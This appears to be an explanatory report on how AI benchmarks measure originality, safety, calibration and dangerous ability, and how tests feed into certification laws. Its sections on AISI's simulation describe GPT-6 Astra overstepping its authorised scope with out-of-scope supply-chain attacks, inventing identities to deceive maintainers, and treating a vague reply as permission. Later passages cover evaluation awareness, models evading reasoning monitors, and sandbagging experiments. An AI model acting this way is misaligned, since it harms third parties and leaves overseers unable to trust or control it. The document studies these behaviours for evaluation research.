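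Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that only about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof in late November. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

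The errors aren't a good reason to dismiss the whole collection. A Lean proof is strong evidence that a result is true if the Lean statement matches the intended problem, but it doesn't show that the result is new or that anyone can learn from the proof. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician quotes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

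Some of the originality may lie in the questions. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of certain questions, because they were very specific or went against what experts believed. They suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI didn't answer Scientific American's enquiry about this and hasn't published the prompts, so outsiders can't tell. If the mathematicians are right, a benchmark with fixed statements could not have measured the model's ability to pose such questions.

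### Two studies that their original authors rejected

Lean can't check most research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. One question was about the personas language models can adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data a model receives has changed. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on the model, plus computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the agents' work as if it were a conference submission.

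They rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing faults. But they gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and inconclusive tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When automated reviewers criticised the research design, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on.

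However, originality scored 3 out of 4 for one paper and 2 out of 4 for the other, the highest or joint-highest mark among the four criteria. Quality and clarity scored lower. The research team disagreed about whether the agents had lacked creativity or judgement.

The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, run on one of the questions with a different harness, failed in similar ways, so the problem probably wasn't specific to Claude. The study doesn't include Astra or the model behind OpenAI's manuscripts.

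### Whether benchmarks select against originality, ignore it or reward it indirectly

Benchmarks can select against originality on particular questions, such as the number sequence whose answer key accepts only 16. Choosing models by first-try scores can also favour training that narrows the range of problems they can solve. But none of these studies compared similar models to see whether the higher scorers produced fewer new results, so they don't show that choosing by score makes models less original.

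The claim that most benchmarks ignore originality is easier to defend than the claim that they select against it. Most give the same credit for a new method as for a familiar one, and no credit for asking a better question. FrontierMath Erdős is an exception, because every solution was new when the test began. But it isn't one of the nine tests in version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, so a buyer who uses that index gives those results no direct weight.

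Originality seems to have risen with general ability from one generation of models to the next. In 2025, OpenAI staff mistook GPT-5's literature search for new mathematics, and less than a year later Astra solved problems that were actually open. General scores are a less reliable guide to differences in originality between current rivals. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 matched or beat Astra on the Artificial Analysis index, but it solved none of the Erdős problems. Astra officially solved two, and it solved those two in all ten attempts that Epoch AI reports, so its successes were not flukes. Two problems are too few for a reliable ranking, but a mathematician choosing between the two models could learn more from them than from the index.

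## What safety benchmarks measure

Developers and researchers use "safety" to describe tests of three different things. A test of harmful ability measures whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network. A test of disposition measures what the model tends to do, for example whether it follows its instructions when breaking them would help it finish a task. A test of reliability measures how often the model fails and whether its stated confidence helps predict those failures.

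| Kind of test | Is a high score good news? | Should general ability raise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful ability | No, unless the tester has reversed the scale | Yes |
| Disposition | Yes, if a higher score means safer behaviour and the model didn't earn it by refusing everything | Not necessarily |
| Reliability | Yes | Usually |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a test of harmful ability called Zero Energy in late 2026. Each model had to take control of part of a fictional company's well-defended network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and repaired their own tools, skills that also make a model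 good at honest technical work.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists reasons not to treat the result as a forecast of real attacks. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI also notes that a better harness, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve results, so Sol's score of zero doesn't prove that Sol could never succeed.

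Zero Energy can't show whether a model would attack anyone without being told to. Disposition tests are meant to measure such tendencies, often by counting the harmful requests a model refuses. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) notes that researchers have begun to score helpfulness as well, since a model that refused every request would otherwise get a perfect score.

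A model can also look unwilling to do harm because it is incompetent. AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, measures how much of each task an agent completes, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails can score as well as one that refuses. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on this test. Llama-3.1-8B scored as the safest, and it had the second-lowest score on GPQA, a set of science questions.

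Reliability is the closest of the three to ordinary ability. A model that makes fewer mistakes is more useful and less likely to cause an accident, so the same improvement should raise both its ability and safety scores.

### The safetywashing study

Developers often publish safety scores alongside ability scores, and both tend to rise with each new model. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether the safety scores measure anything separate from ability. The title refers to presenting gains in general ability as progress on safety.

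The researchers began with 26 chat models and 12 ability benchmarks, including MMLU and the school mathematics test GSM8K. They rescaled each benchmark's scores to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores would not dominate. They then found the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varied most from model to model. This sum, which statisticians call the first principal component, captured 70.8% of the variance in the scores. A model's value on it is its general capability score. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, Llama-2 7B scored −1.86, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

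Next, the researchers ran the models on safety benchmarks, reversing the scale where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model. They then ranked the models by general capability and by each safety score and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 100% if the rankings are identical, about zero if they are unrelated and −100% if they are opposite. Two capability benchmarks in the study had an average correlation of 67.5%, and the researchers counted anything below 40% as low.

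| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday right and wrong | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that a judge prefers | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to defeat refusals | −31.4% |
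| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding ethical violations in text games | −53.0% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The researchers also compared safety scores with estimates of the computing power used in training, which were available for 21 of the models, and found similar results. ETHICS scores had a correlation of 81.6% with training compute, so a developer could expect a better score simply by training a bigger model.

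ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI both concern morality. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise wrongdoing, while MACHIAVELLI records how it behaves in a game. Recognising that an act is wrong takes ability, but a model that recognises this may still commit the act. Ren and colleagues suggest this difference as an explanation for how scores on the two tests relate to general ability, but warn against classifying tests by such reasoning without measuring the correlation.

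The social-bias test BBQ shows why they are wary. The correlation was −37.3% on items like the one about Maria and John, where the text doesn't say who is strong, and 76.8% on companion items where the text does give the answer. The test's designers included the companion items for comparison, but according to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind has reported scores on them as a measure of safety.

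The sycophancy result is a possible case of selection against a safety quality. With a correlation of about −0.67, the formula for unscored qualities implies that picking the best of ten models by general capability would on average yield a model one standard deviation more sycophantic than a typical candidate. This estimate applies only to a choice among models as varied as these 26, which range from very small to fairly large.

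WMDP's correlation is negative because its scale is reversed, so a model that knows more gets a lower score. A developer can't improve the score by making the model more capable, which makes WMDP useless for safetywashing. But its ranking of models is nearly the reverse of their ranking by general capability. It is most informative about models whose developers have tried to remove dangerous knowledge, which is one of the uses it was designed for.

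Ren and colleagues conclude that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined track general ability closely, but the proportion depends heavily on which benchmarks they included. They count GPQA as a safety benchmark because its designers hoped its difficult questions would help researchers study how people can supervise models that know more than they do. Developers usually publish GPQA scores to show that a model is good at science, and few buyers would take them as a promise of safety. TruthfulQA and ETHICS are stronger evidence that safety benchmarks can track general ability.

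### Two measures of calibration

The formula used to compute a safety score can determine whether the score is separate from ability. For example, a cautious buyer would want to compare models on calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The study uses two measures of calibration, the Brier score and root-mean-square calibration error, and lower is better on both.

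In its simplest form, the Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's confidence in its answer and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For example, model A might be right on 60% of questions with a stated confidence of 60% on every question, while model B is right on 90% with a stated confidence of 100% on every question.

| | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score |
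|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 |
| Model B | 90% | 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Model A describes its own reliability perfectly and model B is overconfident, yet B has the better Brier score. The Brier score is the sum of two parts:

Brier score = (calibration error)² + average of p(1 − p)

Here p is the model's chance of being right at a given level of confidence. The second part shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%, however poorly the model's confidence matches its accuracy. The two parts are 0.01 and 0.09 for model B, and 0 and 0.24 for model A.

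Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score on MMLU had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while calibration error had a 20.1% correlation. For image classifiers, the correlations were 98.5% and 15.2%. A developer using the Brier score could therefore claim better calibration after improving only accuracy. The score is still reasonable for comparing calibration methods on a single model, because accuracy then changes little.

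### What a correlation can and cannot establish

A correlation of 82% between ETHICS scores and general capability has several possible explanations. ETHICS may test reading and reasoning rather than moral judgement. Moral judgement may improve as models get better at reading and reasoning. Or the companies that spend most on ability may also spend most on safety training, so that both scores rise together. Comparing finished models can't distinguish between these explanations. An experiment could, for example by giving one model extra safety training, checking that its general ability stayed the same, and measuring whether its ETHICS score changed.

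Ren and colleagues accept that ability can improve safety. They expect more capable systems to cause fewer accidents, but also to let malicious users do more damage. They mainly argue that safety research money should go to faults that will remain as models improve, rather than faults that will disappear anyway. If a safety ranking nearly matches the general ranking, a buyer learns little from checking both, but the model at the top may still be safer than those below it.

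A low correlation doesn't make a test good, as Ren and colleagues also say. Random scores would have a correlation near zero. R-Judge is a more realistic example. In this test, a model reads records of agents' actions and labels each record safe or unsafe. Wang and colleagues scored the test in several ways.

| Way of scoring R-Judge | Always answers "safe" | Always answers "unsafe" | Correlation with MMLU |
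|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity: share of safe records labelled safe | 1.00 | 0 | 0.16 |
| F1, the official measure | 0 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Balanced accuracy: average success on safe and unsafe records | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Specificity is almost independent of ability, but a program that labels every record safe would get a perfect score. F1 combines the share of flagged records that are unsafe with the share of unsafe records that are flagged. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 of 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.69, which is higher than five of the 21 models tested. Balanced accuracy is the only one of the three metrics on which both programs score poorly, and it correlates strongly with MMLU. Dropping every safety metric that correlates with ability would therefore remove the best of the three and keep specificity.

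### Results on newer models

Ren and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier. Wang and colleagues came closest to repeating that work on later models, testing up to 22 released in 2024 and 2025. They compared R-Judge and AgentHarm with InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent resists malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. In each column, a higher number means a safer result.

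| Model | R-Judge specificity | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Each of the first three models in the table ranked first out of 18 on a different test. The tests measure different behaviours, so their disagreement doesn't suggest that any of them is faulty. A buyer who sees one number labelled "agent safety" therefore needs to ask which behaviour it covers.

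The researchers also combined MMLU and GPQA into a knowledge score. It correlated at 0.60 with success on customer-service tasks, but at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. More knowledgeable models tended to do better on the customer-service tasks but also to misbehave more. With 21 models, chance alone would produce a correlation as strong as −0.44 about one time in 20, and the evidence is weaker still because several of the models came from the same companies.

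Wang and colleagues found that correlations based on a small sample of models can mislead. Among their first seven models, R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between recognising harmless behaviour and refusing harmful tasks. Among 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

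Honesty may be a clearer case of a disposition that doesn't improve with ability. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) first establishes what a model believes, then pressures it to say something else. It counts a statement that contradicts the belief as a lie, while a mistaken belief, honestly stated, lowers only the accuracy score. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but not more honest. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) makes the same comparison and gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet 86% for accuracy but 69% for honesty. With extended reasoning switched off, the model scored 74% for honesty.

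MASK reasonably doesn't count evasive replies as lies, since declining to answer isn't lying. But a model that always changed the subject would appear perfectly honest, so buyers also need the evasion rate, just as they need the abstention rate when comparing factual accuracy.

Other tests have found little connection between ability and disposition. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.10 between models' Arena ratings and their tendency to avoid dangerous actions. On *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), scores ran from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 agent-safety benchmarks, found several in which agents took actions they had recognised as unsafe. Some benchmarks also found more misbehaviour in more capable models, though the review calls this evidence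 preliminary.

### What remains after removing general ability

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for patterns in benchmark scores that general ability doesn't explain. It applies the same statistical method as Ren and colleagues to a large collection of ability benchmarks from 2023 onwards. The first component captured about half the variance. After removing it, Epoch AI found only one other component that stood out from random noise, and only barely.

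Models scored high on this second component if they were good at agent tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Claude, hence the title. Epoch AI thinks the component reflects Anthropic's decision to concentrate on coding agents.

The analysis can't confirm or refute the safetywashing study, because none of the benchmarks it weights most heavily measures safety. But Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why scores rise together. A single underlying ability may drive every score, so that a developer who improves it improves them all. Or the abilities may be unrelated, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. If the second reason explains some of the correlation between ability and safety, that part could vanish when a developer cuts its spending on safety.

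Correlations also depend on which models a study includes. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between ability benchmarks on different subjects, close to the average Ren and colleagues found for the benchmarks in their study. Epoch AI warns that comparing models released years apart inflates these correlations, because newer models beat much older ones at almost everything. The same effect may inflate correlations between safety tests and general ability.

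### A test on which the stronger model did worse

In September 2026, AISI reported a simulation in which a more capable model behaved worse than its predecessors. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that the real target relies on.

Each run placed a model in the middle of a difficult security exercise with a named target. Earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. The researchers wanted to see whether the model would attack other people's software outside its permitted targets. Language models simulated the computers, websites and people, so the model being tested couldn't reach any real system. AISI switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, separate safeguards designed to block such attacks,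 because it was testing the model's own behaviour.

GPT-6 Astra completed an out-of-scope attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). In some runs, Astra invented identities to deceive software developers or used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

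The rates reflect a model's ability as well as its willingness. Many attempts ended because the model couldn't create an account, and a model that is better at such steps will complete more attacks even if it is no more willing to start them. This may explain some of the gap between Astra and Sol. AISI also wrote the scenarios to bring out this behaviour, so 29.2% is not an estimate of how often Astra would do it in ordinary use.

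In the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra out of scope in early testing, complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49 when a sentence was added to the instructions saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Some of the original attacks may therefore have come from a loose reading of vague limits. Vagueness is a weaker excuse for the four that remained.

Astra also asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs on those ten scenarios, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. The reply was always the same automated message telling it to use its best judgement, and Astra treated this as approval in 44% of runs. A benchmark that gave credit for asking would have ranked Astra the most cautious of the three.

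OpenAI's own tests ranked the models in the opposite order. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the software security company Socket, quotes OpenAI as saying that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI concludes that Astra is less likely overall to break security and safety restrictions.

Both results can be true, because the situations differed. Astra may have learned to respect limits in most kinds of task but not in a long, failing exercise with an apparent way to reach the internet. A buyer who relied on OpenAI's test would choose Astra, while one who relied on AISI's would choose Sol or GPT-5.5. It also matters how closely a test resembles the model's training. In an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training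 the model.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises that it is being tested. In AISI's simulation, this may have made Astra behave worse than it would in real use. Astra sometimes reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave this as a reason for attacking them. The usual worry is that a model will behave better when it recognises a test.

Souly and colleagues' manual review of the models' written reasoning suggests that Astra raised such points more often than Sol or GPT-5.5, which could explain part of the rise in attacks from one model to the next. The researchers say they can't confidently attribute the rise to this, and their evidence gives good reasons for doubt. Astra often called the same target real at one moment and simulated at another, and it attacked some targets after describing them as probably real. It also dismissed a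 64-character string as fake because it miscounted the length as 63. The talk of simulation may have been an excuse for attacks it would have made anyway.

Reading a model's reasoning can also fail to detect test awareness. The researchers' automated tools missed some of Astra's remarks about being tested because Astra wrote differently from earlier models, and a model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

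Suppose two models each stay within their limits in 99% of test runs. In real use, one still does so 99% of the time, but the other does so only 90% of the time because its good behaviour depends on features that happen to appear in tests. Their test records are identical, so choosing by those records can't favour the better model, and running the same test more times won't help.

Training on these tests has the same weakness, since both models would earn the same reward. To tell them apart, a tester has to change the features the second model relies on. AISI tried this by making its simulation more realistic, for example by giving the simulator tools to correct details it had previously got wrong. Testers can also compare test results with behaviour in real use.

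### What a clean record is worth

Even if a test matches real use exactly, a model with no observed failures may still fail fairly often. If it fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model passes n trials without a failure, the usual 95% upper limit on its failure rate is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance, which is about 3/n. For 1,000 trials, the limit is 0.3%, so the model could still fail about 3,000 times in a million uses.

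| Trials without a failure | Highest rate still plausible | Failures per million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Showing that failures happen no more than once in a million uses would take about three million trials with no failures. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $168, so three million runs would cost about $500 million. A thousand trials may be plenty for failures that do little harm, but they are far too few for an agent that could delete a hospital's records.

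The bound also assumes that the trials are independent. If a tester runs 100 scenarios ten times each and a model always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the 1,000 runs contain only 100 independent trials, and the bound rises from 0.3% to 3%. AISI ran each of its scenarios five times. It tested GPT-5.5 on a smaller set than the other models, so that model's score of zero also calls for some caution. If the set had 50 independent runs, for instance, a true rate of almost 6% would still be plausible, which is close to Sol's 6.3%.

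A clean record is even weaker evidence of safety when a developer uses it to choose which model to release. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a model on 1,000 trials each, and every version really fails 0.3% of the time. Each version has about a 5% chance of a clean record, but there is about a 40% chance that at least one of the ten will have one. If the developer releases that version and publishes only its result, customers will see a perfect score that the model got by luck.

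Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI added a similar warning that the absence of observed failures did not establish reliability across settings.

### What incidents and monitoring add

Real incidents can reveal failures that nobody had thought to test for. In the summer of 2026, AISI found that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations, which it called new behaviour. Souly and colleagues then built their simulation around that incident and similar ones at other organisations, and could measure this kind of failure in several models.

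An incident shows that a failure is possible but is weak evidence of how common it is. Willison found the attacks in AISI's evaluation unsurprising because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the developers' cyber classifiers. The same model might never carry out such attacks in ordinary office use.

Collections of incidents also depend on what people report. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. One entry, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Raises Concerns Over Academic Integrity and Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), has an AI-written summary and combines a complaint about missing citations in mathematics with fears about Astra's hacking abilities. The number of such entries reflects press attention as well as harm. A widely used model will also have more entries than an obscure one with a higher failure rate.

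Developers can estimate a model's total number of failures by monitoring it in use. Suppose a monitor checks a million tasks and correctly flags 1,500 failures. If earlier trials showed that the monitor catches half of all failures, the true number is about 3,000, or 0.3% of tasks. At that rate, a test of 100 trials would find no failures about three times in four. The estimate depends on the assumed detection rate, and language-model monitors have missed much of the cheating on complex programming tasks.

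Detection may also get harder. OpenAI found that models in Astra's class could evade the monitors that read their reasoning, though mostly when testers told them to try.

Tests based on past incidents also mainly cover failures that have already happened. AISI thinks it can greatly expand these tests, but says that finding failures no earlier model has shown remains an urgent, unsolved problem. A developer that discovers such a failure through monitoring can withdraw the model, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, but only after customers have used it.

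## How test results are used in certificates, laws and safety thresholds

Regulators and certifiers try to stop unsafe systems before customers use them, and some do this by setting a pass mark, the test score a system must reach to be approved. All the candidates can pass a certification test, or none can, whereas a leaderboard always has a winner, even if every model on it is bad.

Misjudging a test's difficulty does more harm when the test has a pass mark than when it only ranks models. If the questions are easier than intended, every model on a leaderboard scores higher and the order may hardly change, but with a pass mark, some systems will get certificates they don't deserve. The choice of harness also matters more with a pass mark, because a different harness can turn a fail into a pass.

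### Why a system below the mark can pass

Suppose a certification test has 200 questions and a pass mark of 95%, so a system can make at most ten mistakes. A system that is right 93% of the time makes 14 mistakes on average and ought to fail. But the number varies from one set of questions to the next, with a standard deviation of 3.6, so the system has a 16.6% chance of passing.

If the developer can try again with new questions, the chance of passing at least once in k independent attempts is

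1 − (1 − 0.166)^k

which is about 60% for five attempts. (This is the pass@k formula, applied to a whole exam instead of a single problem.)

| True accuracy | Passes on one attempt | Passes at least once in five |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8% | 4% |
| 93% | 17% | 60% |
| 95% | 58% | 99% |
| 97% | 96% | Over 99.9% |

Retakes help a good system that was unlucky the first time, but they raise the chance of passing much more for a system that should fail. A tester could raise the pass mark to 98%, which allows only four mistakes. A system with a true accuracy of 95% would then pass less than 3% of the time, but one with 97% would pass only 28% of the time. A longer test can keep out weak systems without failing so many good ones. With 2,000 questions and the original 95% mark, the 93% system would pass less than one time in 1,000, even with five attempts.

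The 60% figure assumes that each attempt uses new questions and that the system hasn't changed. If the tester reuses the questions and the system always gives the same answers, a retake will produce the same result. If the developer learns which answers were wrong and corrects only those, the retake mostly measures the corrections. A developer could also enter five versions and certify the one that passes, but a score selected this way tends to overstate the system's ability, an effect known as the winner's curse.

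### China's refusal tests

China's rules for generative AI services come closest to setting a simple pass mark. In March 2024, TC260, a national standards committee, published security requirements for these services. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, the requirements set a clear standard for the security assessment in China's Interim Measures on generative AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in its translation that the committee later based a national standard on the requirements.

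According to the website Tech Jacks Solutions, this standard, GB/T 45654, requires a provider to have a bank of at least 500 questions that its service should refuse to answer, and the service must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300. The provider also needs at least 500 legitimate questions, and the service may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of 300. Using both tests avoids the main weakness of counting refusals alone, because a service that refused everything would pass the first test but fail the second.

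Sampling luck matters fairly little here, because the 300 questions drawn are a large part of the bank of 500. A service that would wrongly answer 35 of the 500 refusal questions, or 7%, would pass only about one time in 40. The choice of questions for the bank matters more. Blunt requests make a much easier test than disguised ones, and if each provider assembles its own bank, two services with the same score may have taken very different tests.

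The pass mark also tolerates many failures. A service that refuses exactly 95% of forbidden requests will answer 50,000 out of every million.

A service can fail because of its refusal rate, but an acceptable rate alone isn't enough for approval. The requirements, as translated by CSET, also cover training data, its annotation, safety measures and a separate set of questions for testing generated content. TC260 doesn't enforce the requirements itself, but regulators refer to its specifications when they enforce their own rules.

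### Benchmarks in the EU AI Act

European law mentions benchmarks but sets no threshold score. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, a general-purpose model counts as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable technical tools, "including indicators and benchmarks". The European Commission can also decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact. It must consider criteria that include the number of parameters, the training data, the computing power used in training, and the types of material the model handles, such as text or images (Prighter, *Annex XIII*). Eriksson and colleagues say benchmarks also matter for this decision, and they expect benchmarks to help show that high-risk AI systems are accurate, robust and secure.

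The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ basic calculations, which is the only number in these rules. A developer can work out the number of calculations without testing the model, but it may become a worse guide to ability over time, because developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with fewer calculations.

Recital 111, in the Act's introductory notes, calls for benchmarks that are "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. Such benchmarks would need construct validity, and the review by Bean and colleagues suggests that this would be hard to demonstrate for many benchmarks.

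The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes applying the rule by combining results from a varied set of existing benchmarks into a general measure of capability, then using that measure to identify models with high-impact capabilities. The statistical method for combining the results is the same one Ren and colleagues used.

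Such a measure could work well for harmful abilities that rise with general capability, such as knowledge useful for biological weapons, but it would be a poor guide to dispositions such as honesty.

Unlike a fixed pass mark, the cut-off can also rise as the best models improve, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those of the most advanced models. But an older model does not become less able to do harm when the cut-off rises.

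### What auditors check in Illinois and California

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent safety audits of the most advanced AI models, according to Morrison Foerster's briefing *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit rule to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. From 2028, these developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable, material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

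The Act requires each developer's plan to describe how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous abilities, but it does not specify any benchmark or score. Each year, an outside auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, where it departed from the requirements, and how good its internal controls are.

A developer's plan might treat a model as dangerous if it takes over a practice network in at least 10 of 20 runs. If a new model succeeds in 9, an auditor can check that the developer completed all 20 runs, counted correctly and followed its own rule. The Act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether 10 was a sensible threshold, but outsiders may be able to, because the developer must publish a summary of the results when it releases the model.

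The Act also requires developers to report certain serious incidents within 72 hours, including cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring and so greatly increases the risk of catastrophe. They don't have to report deception in a test designed to bring it out, which gives them less reason to avoid testing for it.

California passed two laws about auditing in September 2026. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. Each organization that applies must list the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use, so the state will review the assessors' choices instead of choosing the tests itself.

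No developer has to hire one of these organisations, and the California State Senate describes the framework as voluntary. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that the developer had done to a recognised standard is relevant but doesn't settle the case.

A developer could hire several of these organisations and publish only the most favourable assessment. The law forbids payments that depend on the result, but it doesn't require developers to disclose earlier assessments.

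Under the second law, only registered auditors may sell audits of whether a company's controls meet state law from 2029, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They must avoid conflicts of interest and sign a statement that they followed the law's rules. This statement covers how they did the audit and does not certify that the model is safe.

| Rule | Test or number in the rule | What a score does |
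|---|---|---|
| China's GB/T 45654 | At least 95% of forbidden questions refused, at most 5% of legitimate ones | Decides whether a service meets this requirement |
| EU AI Act | Benchmarks without a score, and 10²⁵ calculations | Serves as one input to classification |
| Illinois's audit law | None; developers set their own thresholds | Counts only as the developer's plan provides |
| California's SB 813 | None; assessors propose their own benchmarks | Informs a voluntary assessment |
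| California's AB 1405 | None | Has no set role |

Lawmakers have a good reason not to name a benchmark, because benchmarks can become outdated. If a law had required SWE-bench Verified in 2024, developers would now have to run a test that OpenAI, which created it, no longer considers useful. The disadvantage of the American approach is that two developers can both comply without running the same test.

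### Developers' own thresholds

The thresholds that Illinois leaves to developers include OpenAI's Critical level for cyber abilities and Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 levels for chemical and biological weapons. Developers cannot safely test for these levels by letting a model attack a power grid or help build a weapon, so they have to use easier substitutes, such as attacks on a practice network or questions about laboratory methods.

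If a model fails a test that is easier than the real task, that can rule out the ability to do the real task. A model that can't take over an undefended practice network, for example, probably can't take over a defended one. Passing the easier test is much weaker evidence that the model can do the real task. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on AISI's Zero Energy network, but that result didn't show how the model would do against a company with human defenders.

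Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability. A model with the ability would pass their test 95% of the time, and a model without it would pass 40% of the time. If the new model fails, the chance that it has the ability falls to 2%. If it passes, the chance rises only to 37%.

After a pass, the developer can build a harder test, ask experts, or restrict the model as a precaution. At 37%, the decision depends on the burden of proof. A developer that restricts a model until it can rule out the danger will restrict this one, while a developer that waits for proof of danger will release it.

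A failed test is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. If a poor harness or deliberate underperformance made capable models fail 30% of the time instead of 5%, there would be an 11% chance that a model that failed was capable.

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while keeping their scores on tests of harmless ones. The researchers could also train models to hide particular abilities or hit a chosen score. They caused this behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that any developer has done the same. But a developer gains from a low score when a high one would bring restrictions or legal duties, and a model that recognises a test might underperform without its developer's knowledge.

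### Whether passing predicts results in use

Medical exam questions include the relevant facts. A patient has to decide which symptoms to mention and whether to trust the reply, so a model can do well on the exam and still be of little help. A study that Eriksson and colleagues cite found that most existing medical benchmarks also didn't reflect what clinicians wanted from AI, and that none covered the tasks clinicians wanted most urgently.

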